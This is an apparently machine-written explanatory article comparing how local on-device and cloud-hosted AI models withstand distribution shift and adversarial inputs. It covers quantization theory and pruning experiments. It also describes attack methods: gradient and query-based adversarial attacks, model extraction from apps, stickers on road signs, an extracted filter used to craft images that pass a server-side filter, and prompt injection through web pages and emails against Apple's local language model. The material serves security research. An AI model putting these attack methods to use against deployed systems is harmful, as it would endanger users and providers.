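# Robustness of local and cloud-hosted AI models to distribution shift and adversarial inputs

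## What differs between a local model and a cloud model

A machine-learning model consists of numbers, called weights, that a developer has tuned on example data, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. For example, a model might turn a photo into a label or an email into a two-line summary. A local model is stored and run on the user's own phone, laptop or car, or in their browser. A cloud model runs on a provider's servers, and the user's device sends it queries over a network. Phones now use both, sometimes for the same feature.

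Local and cloud models can both fail on inputs that differ from their training data or that someone designed to make them fail. Comparing a phone's model with a provider's server model rarely shows the effect of location alone, because the two usually differ in other ways. The phone's model is usually smaller and uses lower-precision numbers. Anyone who takes the app apart may be able to read the model file, and the developer seldom sees the model fail.

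### One request, two routes

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models and defences against them, illustrates the parts of local inference with an app that checks a photo of a mole for signs of melanoma. The app gets the image from the camera through an operating system interface, such as CameraX on Android. Its preprocessing code shrinks the image to the size the model expects and rescales the pixel values. The model file holds the weights, the order of operations and the list of labels. A runtime, the software that executes such files, loads it into memory and sends the operations to the phone's main processor, graphics chip or dedicated neural processor. Some apps run all or part of this inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose contents the rest of the device cannot read. Finally, the app turns the model's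 output into a prediction and a referral to a dermatologist.

Problems can start at any of these points. Huang and colleagues review a case in which attackers degraded a model's performance by tampering with the code that resizes, rotates or normalises the image, without changing the model file.

In a cloud version of the app, the phone captures the photo, sends it in a request and displays the answer. The provider's servers store the model file and supply the runtime and hardware to run it. Preprocessing can happen on the phone or the servers.

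Cloud providers rarely publish the details of how they process requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design description from 2024, explains how its servers handle requests that are too heavy for its phones. If the request is to summarise a long email, for example, the phone puts together the prompt, the choice of model and the settings for running it. A load balancer proposes a few servers with spare capacity. The phone checks their certificates and encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. One server then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

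*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) independently examined the phone's side of this exchange. It found that the phone uses the published protocol, with some deviations in how it handles the single-use tokens that admit each request.

The relay and the load balancer cannot read the email they help to deliver, so any screening for hostile content has to happen on the phone or inside the server that runs the model.

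### What changes along with the location

Moving a model file from a phone to a data centre would by itself change the model's answers only through small rounding differences between chips. Five other things usually change at the same time.

| What changes | Local model, typically | Cloud model, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Size and numerical precision | A few billion parameters, a few bits per number | Many more parameters, often more bits per number |
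| Who can read the weights | Anyone able to take the app or device apart | The provider's staff |
| Who controls the input path and the hardware | The owner of the device, who may be the attacker | The user chooses what to send; the provider controls the rest |
| Who can monitor and update | The developer sees little, and updates wait for users to install them | The provider can log queries, block accounts and change the model for everyone at once |
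| How many identical copies exist | Up to hundreds of millions, on devices the developer does not control | A small number, all under the provider's management |

Local models are smaller than cloud models because the devices they run on have less memory. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter language model takes up 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The larger model far exceeds a phone's memory, and the smaller would leave almost no room for anything else. Developers therefore choose small language models, with up to a few billion parameters, and quantize them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits.

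Size, precision and preprocessing affect what the model computes. The other differences mostly affect what an attacker can learn, whether anybody notices the attack, and how long the attack keeps working.

A cloud provider can fix a vulnerability for all its users by updating one deployment, while a fix for a local model has to be installed on each device. An attack can reach many users in either case, because all users of a cloud service query the same deployment, and an attack that works on one copy of a local model will probably work on every other copy of the same version. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a research post from the organisation behind the RSA security conference, puts the number of devices able to run Apple's local language model at 200 million or more in December 2025. In October 2025, RSAC told Apple about a prompt-injection attack on that model, in which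 the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads instead of doing its task. Apple shipped protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, but devices on older versions stayed exposed until their owners updated.

### Shifted inputs and hostile inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on catalogue photos of furniture might be given a photo of a dim hallway. Some of these differences are corruptions, which are non-malicious degradations such as sensor noise, compression artefacts or blur from a shaking hand. Natural shifts arise in the world rather than from image processing, such as when the classifier is given photos of chairs in a style that appeared after its training.

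Researchers often test models on software-generated corruptions because these are easier to collect than naturally corrupted images, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes. But such tests are of limited use for predicting robustness to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift falls above or below the level predicted from its ordinary accuracy by a line fitted to standard models. This helps when comparing a small model with a large one, since the large one often has higher accuracy everywhere. The study compared effective robustness to each synthetic shift with effective robustness to each natural one. Some synthetic shifts were better predictors than others, but none correlated highly with all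 the natural shifts.

The 2021 study found some selections of corruptions much more predictive than others. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that classifiers trained to handle Gaussian noise tend to do poorly on other distortions. So even if a phone model withstands artificial blur, its behaviour in a new country or on a new camera remains to be tested.

An adversarial input is designed to make a model err or disobey its instructions, such as a stop sign with stickers placed so that a car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign. How an attacker makes one depends on their access to the model. White-box access, which a researcher gets by downloading a public model, means having the weights and being able to compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the model towards an error. With black-box access, an attacker can only send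 inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an image-labelling website. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides evasion attacks in the same way.

Someone who copies a model file out of an app has nearly white-box access, but files for phones normally support only running the model forwards, not computing gradients. Huang and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converts these files back into a form that supports computing gradients.

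An attacker with only black-box access can still develop adversarial inputs on a different model, called a surrogate. Inputs that fool the surrogate can also fool the target, which is called transfer. For example, a photo altered to fool a model on the attacker's laptop may also fool a cloud service. Huang and colleagues report that an attack using surrogates built with the help of public pre-trained models succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted their models from pre-trained ones.

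Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, without permission. An attacker might unpack an app and look for .tflite files, a common model format on Android, or send a cloud service many questions and train a second model to imitate its answers.

### A fragile model and an exploitable system

A model's robustness is how often it still answers correctly when its input is changed in a certain way. Exploitability is a property of the whole system around the model, and it depends on whether a real attacker can give the model such an input and gain something from the error.

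Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the input, attackers who access the model file, and attackers who observe or disturb the computation while it runs. Accessing the file is often practical, because attackers can install the app on their own phone and extract the model. Controlling the input on someone else's phone is much harder, they argue, because the owner usually decides what the camera captures. Extracting a model therefore does not by itself endanger the app's other users.

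That argument is convincing for the photo of a mole. It is weaker for an email summary, because strangers write emails, and a hostile email reaches a local model as easily as a cloud model. It also fails when the phone's owner is the attacker, such as someone trying to get past a banking app's face check. It doesn't always hold for cameras either, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

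Researchers commonly report an attack success rate from laboratory experiments, which is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. If they fed the altered inputs straight into the model, that rate is evidence about the model's robustness, but the attack could succeed much less often against the finished product.

### Open models in the cloud, closed models on the phone

Location does not determine any of the typical arrangements in the table. For example, some cloud models have public weights. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial endpoints (the network addresses at which providers serve models), counts 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 16 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker can download either model, prepare inputs with white-box access and send them to any of those endpoints.

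Whether the inputs then work depends partly on how closely the hosted model matches the downloaded one. Providers choose their own quantization and add their own safety wrappers, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that the model's name is not enough to identify what a customer gets. An earlier audit, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. The test flagged several endpoints as different, including every Perplexity endpoint in the sample. An attacker with the public weights therefore has nearly white-box access, but doesn't know how much the hosted model differs from those weights.

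The same model can also be local for one user and a cloud model for another. Open-weight models of 9 to 20 billion parameters fit on one data-centre graphics processor at 16 bits per number, and on one consumer card after quantization, according to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026). Comparing the two installations would measure the effect of quantization as well as any effect of location.

A local model does not have to expose its weights to the device's owner. Apple's operating system places its local language model behind an interface, and RSAC found no way for users or apps to reach the readable weights, though this does not prove that there is none. The operating system can also monitor and filter what apps send to the model, so some of the supervision that people associate with the cloud exists on the phone too.

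Apple's servers lack some of the supervision a cloud provider would normally have. Apple built them without a general-purpose logging mechanism and says that its own staff cannot read the requests. The servers could still filter requests automatically, but nobody can search past prompts for an attack. Dittmar and colleagues sent these servers more than 40,000 requests, with about 20 hours of continuous testing. They were benchmarking the model, but a black-box attacker would want the same kind of access.

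### Apple's device and server models in 2026

Paired models are a local model and a cloud model that one provider built for the same task, often deriving one from the other. For example, in June 2026 Apple announced a family of five models developed with Google, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's most capable hardware, has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full set stays in flash storage, and a small component selects the parts each prompt needs and loads them into working memory. The three server models are AFM 3 Cloud for general work, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the model operates other software.

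Two details complicate the usual contrast between small, low-precision local models and large, high-precision cloud models. All five models started from a common foundation before Apple specialised them, so transfer between the phone and the server is plausible but not established. Apple also describes compressing its models with quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for low precision during training, and does not say that this applies only to the device models. Core Advanced is harder to test because Apple sets the number of active parameters separately for each use. A robustness result for dictation, which uses 1 billion, may not hold for a feature that uses 4 billion.

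A company can control the software on servers it does not own. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that Apple devices trust only server software Apple has approved.

Users generally do not choose whether a request runs on the phone or on a server. Menow's *Avec iOS 27, Siri AI peut fouiller dans vos messages* explains that in iOS 27 the phone tries a request locally first and can send a more complex one to the servers; a report in the settings lists the requests that left the device. App developers can choose, and Crosley shows in *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* that they can switch an app to the server model by changing one line of code. Apple began rolling out its new Siri, which uses these models, as an English-language beta in September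 2026 and added five languages in October, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

This routing would distort a simple count of errors in everyday use. The servers receive the harder requests, so their models could make more errors than the phone's model even if they were better at every task. The quality figures Apple published with the announcement compare each new model with its predecessor. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3 percent. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent and its predecessor on 8.7 percent. These figures do not compare the phone with the server or measure performance on degraded or hostile inputs.

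## What threat models and theory predict

An attacker who wants a classifier to misread a photo has an optimisation problem to solve. The classifier has weights $\theta$, the photo is $x$, and the loss is a number that gets higher as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for an altered photo $x'$ with the highest possible loss that still looks like the original:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x')$$

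The condition under "max" limits how much each colour value can change. These values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8, a change people can hardly see. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula as the inner half of adversarial training, in which the developer looks for weights that keep the attacker's maximum as low as possible.

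The formula is the same for a local model and a cloud model. Location changes how cheaply the attacker can solve it.

### What a gradient costs

The fastest way to solve it uses the gradient, the slope of the loss for each input value. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. An attacker with the weights can compute all the slopes in one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the model from output to input. The simplest attack moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) uses a formula for the number of steps that gives 10 when $\varepsilon$ is 8, so the attack takes ten backward passes.

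Without the weights, the attacker has to measure the slopes by sending queries. One query gives the loss on the original photo. The attacker then raises a single value slightly, sends the photo again, and repeats this for every value, which takes 150,529 queries for one gradient and about 1.5 million for ten steps. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, evaluates the model twice per value, which would roughly double the number of queries. *ZOO* also reports that forcing one particular wrong label sometimes takes hundreds of steps.

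This also assumes that the service returns a probability for each label. Attacks are much harder when it returns only the top label, according to *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019).

Attackers can do much better than measuring one value at a time. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the estimator that many attacks use:

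$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker measures, $u$ is a random direction that changes all the values at once, and $\mu$ is a small step size. The attacker can tell from two queries whether moving along $u$ helps and by how much. A single estimate approximates the full gradient poorly, but the average over many directions comes close to it. The attacker rarely needs that much accuracy, because any step that raises the loss helps.

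Prior knowledge further reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Gradients at successive steps are similar, and the structure of images makes some directions more promising than others. *Prior Convictions* (2018) used both facts to improve success rates and query efficiency by a factor of two to six.

An attack that transfers from a surrogate model doesn't need to measure the target model's outputs. If the transferred image fails, it can still be the starting point for an attack that does. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that starts with a perturbation made for transfer and refines it with queries.

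Black-box and white-box access are two ends of a scale. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) measures position on this scale by the number of queries the attacker is allowed. With unlimited queries, the attacker learns the classifier's whole behaviour. The paper also proves that a reliable attack needs a minimum number of queries, which rises with the variety of decision boundaries that training could have produced.

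Where the model runs matters even if the local model's weights are well protected, because attackers can run the model on their own phone as often as they like. At 10 milliseconds each, 150,529 queries would take 25 minutes and cost nothing, and nobody would be monitoring them. A cloud service that charged one dollar per thousand queries would charge about 150 dollars for the same gradient, and its logs could contain 150,529 nearly identical photos. The provider could also add random noise to each answer. The attacker is subtracting two almost equal numbers, so even a little noise can be much larger than the difference. Someone who has extracted the model file can run it without the noise.

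### Size and training data

The best-known theoretical reason to expect small models to be less robust involves the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a model can magnify a change in its input. A model with a low constant cannot react strongly to a small perturbation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits its training data closely can have a low constant only if it has many parameters. For $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a model with $p$ parameters, the constant must be at least of the order of

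$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. If a local model has a hundredth of the cloud model's parameters and learned from the same data, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change with its input, is ten times as high.

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random. A function with a low Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on nearly all high-dimensional inputs, so its chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. The more functions the weights can produce, the more likely it is that one of them fits, but the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different functions grows roughly in proportion to $p$. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is about as large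 as $nd/L^2$.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data better than that noise should allow, which means it has partly memorised it.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them concentrate tightly around their average. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere.
- A small change in the weights changes the function only slightly, and no weight is enormous.

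Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers cases such as models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the previous one.

The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so it allows a large model to be robust but does not guarantee it. The minimum is also very low once the constants are included. *Four Extensions* gives an explicit version in which the square root is multiplied by the margin of fit, which is at most 1, and divided by 512. Even if $nd$ were a hundred times $p$, this version would only prove a minimum below 0.02. So the law helps explain how robustness scales with size, but it can't be used to rate a particular model that runs on a phone.

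Bubeck and Sellke compared the scaling with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, this gave an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million.

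"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust model of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photos, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. But the paper also cites an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. Because the requirement depends so much on the effective dimension, it is hard to say whether today's cloud models are large enough.

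A developer may be able to avoid the law's constraint by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite an experiment in which this helped. The law still applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the small model's minimum depends on its own parameter count. This matters for paired models because the local one is often made by distillation.

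The same counting argument suggests that quantizing the weights matters less than reducing their number. A model with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each can represent at most $2^{bp}$ functions, and the logarithm of this number is proportional to $bp$. Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 would at most double the minimum, whereas removing 99 percent of the weights would multiply it by ten.

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification can require far more training data than ordinary classification. They studied a simple task with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre in $d$ dimensions. They chose the spread so that one training example is enough to classify new points with 1 percent error. To stay accurate when an attacker can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, a learner needs up to about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and they proved that this is necessary up to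 a factor of $\log d$. For photos with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

This bound holds for every model and training method, so a bigger model does not help in this setting. A local and a cloud model trained on the same insufficient data would both fail. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, so the bound applies to worst-case distribution shift as well as to attacks.

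The data distribution can change the result. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values before classification eliminates the need for extra examples, because it removes small perturbations.

### Rounding inside the network

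Lin and colleagues found that rounding inside a quantized model often makes the model more vulnerable to perturbations, even though rounding the input can remove them. They attribute this to perturbations growing as they pass through the network.

A network applies its layers one after another, and each can magnify the change it receives. The Lipschitz constant of the network is at most the product of the constants of its layers:

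$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i} \text{Lip}(\phi_i)$$

If each of 20 layers can magnify a change by a factor of 1.2, the network can magnify it by a factor of up to 38. Most inputs stay far below this limit, but an attacker searches for the ones that approach it. Sensor noise passes through the same layers but is unlikely to point in the direction that grows fastest.

Suppose a layer's outputs range from 0 to 6 and a phone stores them in 3 bits, which allows eight levels about 0.86 apart. If a perturbation moves a value from 2.5 to 2.6, both round to 2.57 and the perturbation disappears. If it moves a value from 2.95 to 3.05, they round to 2.57 and 3.43, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.86. Larger perturbations cross a rounding boundary more often.

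Lin and colleagues tested this on 128 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They compared the first layer's output on clean and adversarial versions of each image, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the relative difference for small perturbations and increased it when $\varepsilon$ was above 3. Even a small initial perturbation may grow enough by the later layers for rounding to increase it further. Perturbations grew more with fewer bits.

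Rounding the weights causes errors even on clean inputs. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) describes how each layer adds error, which later layers can amplify. The paper measures this with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the original and rounded weights, which a developer can compute without test images.

Developers can limit this growth by training with a penalty that pushes each layer's constant towards 1. When Lin and colleagues made the penalty strong enough, their quantized networks withstood a one-step attack better than the full-precision network trained with the same penalty. Low precision therefore doesn't have to make a model fragile, although quantizing without such a penalty can.

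Rounding also makes it harder for an attacker to use the weights. A rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and doesn't help the attacker. Attackers get around this by computing gradients as if the step passed values through unchanged. If a researcher testing the model forgets to do this, or if something else in the model hides the gradient, the model will look more robust than it is. Lin and colleagues retested one quantization defence and measured 71 percent accuracy against an attacker with the weights, but 62 percent against adversarial inputs transferred from another model. More access should not make an attack weaker, so they concluded that the defence was hiding the gradient.

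### Three kinds of attacker

These arguments concern the model, but whether anyone can exploit its weaknesses depends on what the attacker can access. Huang and colleagues distinguish three attackers, and this table shows what each would need. Their survey covers only phones, so the last column extends the scheme to the cloud.

| Adversary | What they need | Local model | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
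| Input-level | Control over what the model receives | Easy on the attacker's own phone; on someone else's, depends on where the input comes from | Easy for the attacker's own queries; for other users, depends on where the input comes from |
| Model-level | Access to the model file | Often possible by unpacking the app | Requires a breach, unless the weights are public |
| Execution-level | A way to observe or disturb the model while it runs | Practical on the attacker's own phone, hard on a victim's | Requires access to the provider's machines |

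The model-level adversary may want to copy the model file or change it. A changed file affects other people only if they install it. The execution-level adversary can defeat encryption because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and the attacker can then copy it from memory. Attackers can also infer the model's structure from power consumption or from traces in the processor's cache.

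Most adversarial attacks combine two of these roles. Huang and colleagues list eight attacks and place seven in groups that involve both the input-level and the model-level adversary. The attacker studies the model on one phone, then must get the prepared input into another. This second step requires either control over the victim's input or a tampered version of the app. Huang and colleagues regard both as impractical and detectable once the app is on users' phones, so they argue that an extracted model does not by itself endanger other users.

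### Sensors, web pages and emails

That argument is weaker where outsiders control the input. How much a copy of the model helps them differs from case to case.

Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants a hidden trigger response in a traffic-sign model and then places the trigger on real signs. That attack requires changing the victim's model. An ordinary adversarial sticker doesn't, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and the app's resizing may blur it. The bound of 8 colour levels per value doesn't describe stickers well, because a sticker changes a small area by a lot. An attacker with a copy of the local model can film the sign and check whether the sticker works before any car drives past. The attacker could use the same sticker against a car that sent its images to a cloud model, but testing it first would mean sending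 queries to the provider.

Attacks are simpler to deliver through web pages. If a browser uses a local model to summarise pages, the author of a page controls all the text the model reads. The author can test versions of the attack on their own copy of the browser and publish one that works. Each visitor who requests a summary then triggers the attack on their own device.

An attacker who sends a hostile email usually can't see how the recipient's model responds, so they can't estimate a gradient from its answers and have to prepare the email elsewhere. If the recipient uses a local model, the attacker can test the email on an identical copy on their own phone. If the recipient uses a cloud assistant, the attacker can open an account and send test emails to themselves, but the provider may notice or limit the number of attempts.

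An attacker who is also the user can submit adversarial inputs directly. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes a company that puts its filter for sexual images on phones to save bandwidth and protect privacy. An attacker extracts the filter, uses it to prepare an image that passes, and then tries the image on the company's servers. In this scenario, publishing the local model makes the cloud model easier to attack.

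Huang and colleagues note that research on phone models has concentrated on image classification. In their section on future work, they list prompt injection as a danger for local language models and warn that poisoned content or misleading sensor signals could make a phone assistant take unauthorised actions, even if the model file is unchanged.

### What a 2026 review counts

Researchers have studied some of these attacks more than others. For *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025. They found 260 distinct records and kept 61 papers, although their introduction gives the number of papers as 71.

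| Category | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Privacy of data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its processing | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Exhausting the device's resources | 1 | 0 |
| Total given by the review | 17 | 44 |

The defence figures add up to 43, so one paper is missing from the breakdown.

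The review's count of zero for adversarial inputs, one of its main findings, does not hold for the wider literature. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) proposes a defence against such inputs for quantized models, and *EI-MTD* (2020) proposes one for models on edge devices, such as phones and sensors. The search probably missed both papers because it required one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", in the title, abstract or keywords. *Defensive Quantization* has none of the five in its title or abstract, and the title of *EI-MTD* uses "edge intelligence" instead.

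How papers are classified also explains some of the gap. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe FakeNN, one of the 44 papers in their review, as a framework against both model theft and adversarial attacks, but their table lists it only under model theft. They classify three obfuscation tools, ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and CustomDLCoder, as protection against theft or reverse engineering, while Huang and colleagues also credit them with mitigating adversarial attacks. These tools hide the weights, which makes gradients harder to obtain but does not make the model's answers more stable.

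The narrower claim that developers seldom use existing defences is more plausible. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) names adversarial training as one of the most effective defences and reports that most of the local models it studied had no protection against adversarial attacks.

### Predictions to test

Theory and threat models give several expectations that experiments or incident reports could contradict:

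- Among models trained for robustness on the same data, smaller ones should lose more accuracy under attack, and distillation should not close the gap. Under ordinary training the large model may be just as fragile, since the law only sets a minimum.
- Ordinary quantization should do little harm under weak perturbations and more under strong ones, especially at very low precision. If robustness stayed the same at 3 or 4 bits without special training, the error-growth explanation would be in trouble.
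- Random corruptions should hurt quantized models less than adversarial inputs of the same size.
- When training data is the bottleneck, a local and a cloud model trained on the same data should fail on many of the same shifted inputs, whatever their sizes.
- An attacker with the weights should need far fewer attempts than one with only queries. A local model derived from a cloud model should also be a better surrogate for it than an unrelated model is.
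- Attacks on deployed products should mostly involve content written by strangers, objects in public places, or users attacking systems that check them. Many successful attacks through photos that victims took of their own belongings would count against the argument about delivery.

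## Experiments on compressed models under noise and distribution shift

Researchers can test the predictions about quantization without a phone by comparing a compressed copy of a model with the original on the same inputs. The copy should perform worse than the original mainly when the inputs are heavily disturbed.

### How quantization rounds a weight

Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Storing each weight in 8 bits allows 256 levels in this range, while 4 bits allows 16. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest level.

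| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Step between levels | 1.5 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.0059 | 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 |
| A weight of 0.234 becomes | 0.2353 | 0.2 |
| Rounding error | 0.0013 | 0.034 |
| Largest possible error | 0.0029 | 0.05 |

Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, give the formula for rounding a number $x$:

$$Q(x) = s\,\big(\text{clip}(\lfloor x/s \rceil + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}) - z\big)$$

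Here $s$ is the step size and the half-brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. The zero-point $z$ shifts the results so that the file can store them as codes from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$. In the 4-bit example, $s$ is 0.1, $z$ is 8 and the codes run from 0 to 15. Dividing 0.234 by 0.1 and rounding gives 2, and adding 8 gives the stored code, 10. The model reads this back as 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2. A value of 0.9 would need code 17, so clipping reduces the code to 15 and the model reads it back as 0.7.

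One extreme weight can reduce the precision of all the others. If the range had to run from −8 to 7, the 4-bit step would be 1 and the weight of 0.234 would round to 0. Many formats limit this loss by giving each small block of weights its own step size.

Developers often also quantize activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Activations depend on the input, so their range isn't known in advance. Some methods measure the range on sample inputs, called calibration data, and then keep it constant. Others compute a new range for each request. W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, while quantization-aware training prepares the model for rounding as it trains.

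Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. A model pruned by 90 percent keeps one weight in ten.

### Comparing a model with its compressed copy

In the standard experiment, researchers compress a trained model, hold everything else fixed, and run the original and compressed versions on clean, corrupted and naturally shifted inputs. For corrupted inputs they often use ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's test photos with noise, blur, fog and other effects added at five levels of severity. For natural shifts they can use ImageNet-A (7,500 unaltered photos chosen because they fool classifiers), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) or ImageNet-Sketch.

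A compressed model may also do worse on clean inputs, so researchers need to compare how much accuracy each version loses when the inputs change. Cha and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on the corrupted photos in ImageNet-C. It classified 55.6 percent of them correctly at full precision but only 28.4 percent with 3-bit weights and activations (W3A3). That 27-point gap includes accuracy the 3-bit model loses even on clean photos. The drop caused by the corruptions is a better measure of lost robustness, and it was 1.7 times as large for the 3-bit model as for the original.

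This design isolates the effect of compression. It does not test the effect of where a model runs, because researchers usually run both versions on the same server hardware. Many only simulate quantization, rounding the numbers but still calculating in ordinary precision. The results also apply to a cloud provider that quantizes its models to save money.

### Early results on pruning

For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. Average accuracy was 76.7 percent without pruning, 75.9 percent with half of the weights removed, and 72.6 percent with 90 percent removed.

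Accuracy changed more for some kinds of object than it did on average. At 90 percent pruning, the change differed significantly from the overall average for 637 of the 1,000 classes. For the strictest form of 8-bit quantization, it did so for 119. The test used a 5 percent significance threshold, so about 50 classes would cross it by chance, and 58 did when the weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, which hardly changes them. On this evidence, 8-bit quantization harms some classes more than others, but the effect is far smaller than with heavy pruning.

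Hooker and colleagues also looked for photos whose most common label changed between the unpruned and pruned models. At 90 percent pruning, they found 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. Even the unpruned models were only 40 percent accurate on a sample of these photos. Eighty-five people who examined photos from the study judged that 44 percent of the affected ones required distinguishing closely related categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others.

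Pruned models also lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, and the difference grew with the level of pruning. Diffenderfer (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, later found that this loss depends on the pruning method. Gradually removing small weights, as Hooker and colleagues had done, did not produce models that were compact, accurate and robust. Methods inspired by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which look for a small subnetwork that can replace the full network, did produce such models, and some matched or exceeded the robustness of the originals even with weights stored in a single bit.

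The best-known figure from that work, 92.75 percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, comes from a collection of compressed models and a component that chooses among them for each input, not from a single compressed model.

### Quantized models that resist noise better

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify a photo by finding the written label that fits it best. They quantized ten models with 16 methods and ran more than 700,000 evaluations.

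The robustness comparison used 8-bit models that had lost less than 2 percent of their accuracy on unshifted images. The test images were from CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur, changed brightness or changed contrast at the middle of five severity levels. On these images, the quantized models' accuracy was on average 8.9 percent higher than the originals' in relative terms, which would be a rise from 60 percent to about 65 percent, for example.

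Quantization generally made the models slightly worse on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. EVA02 B-16 declined the most.

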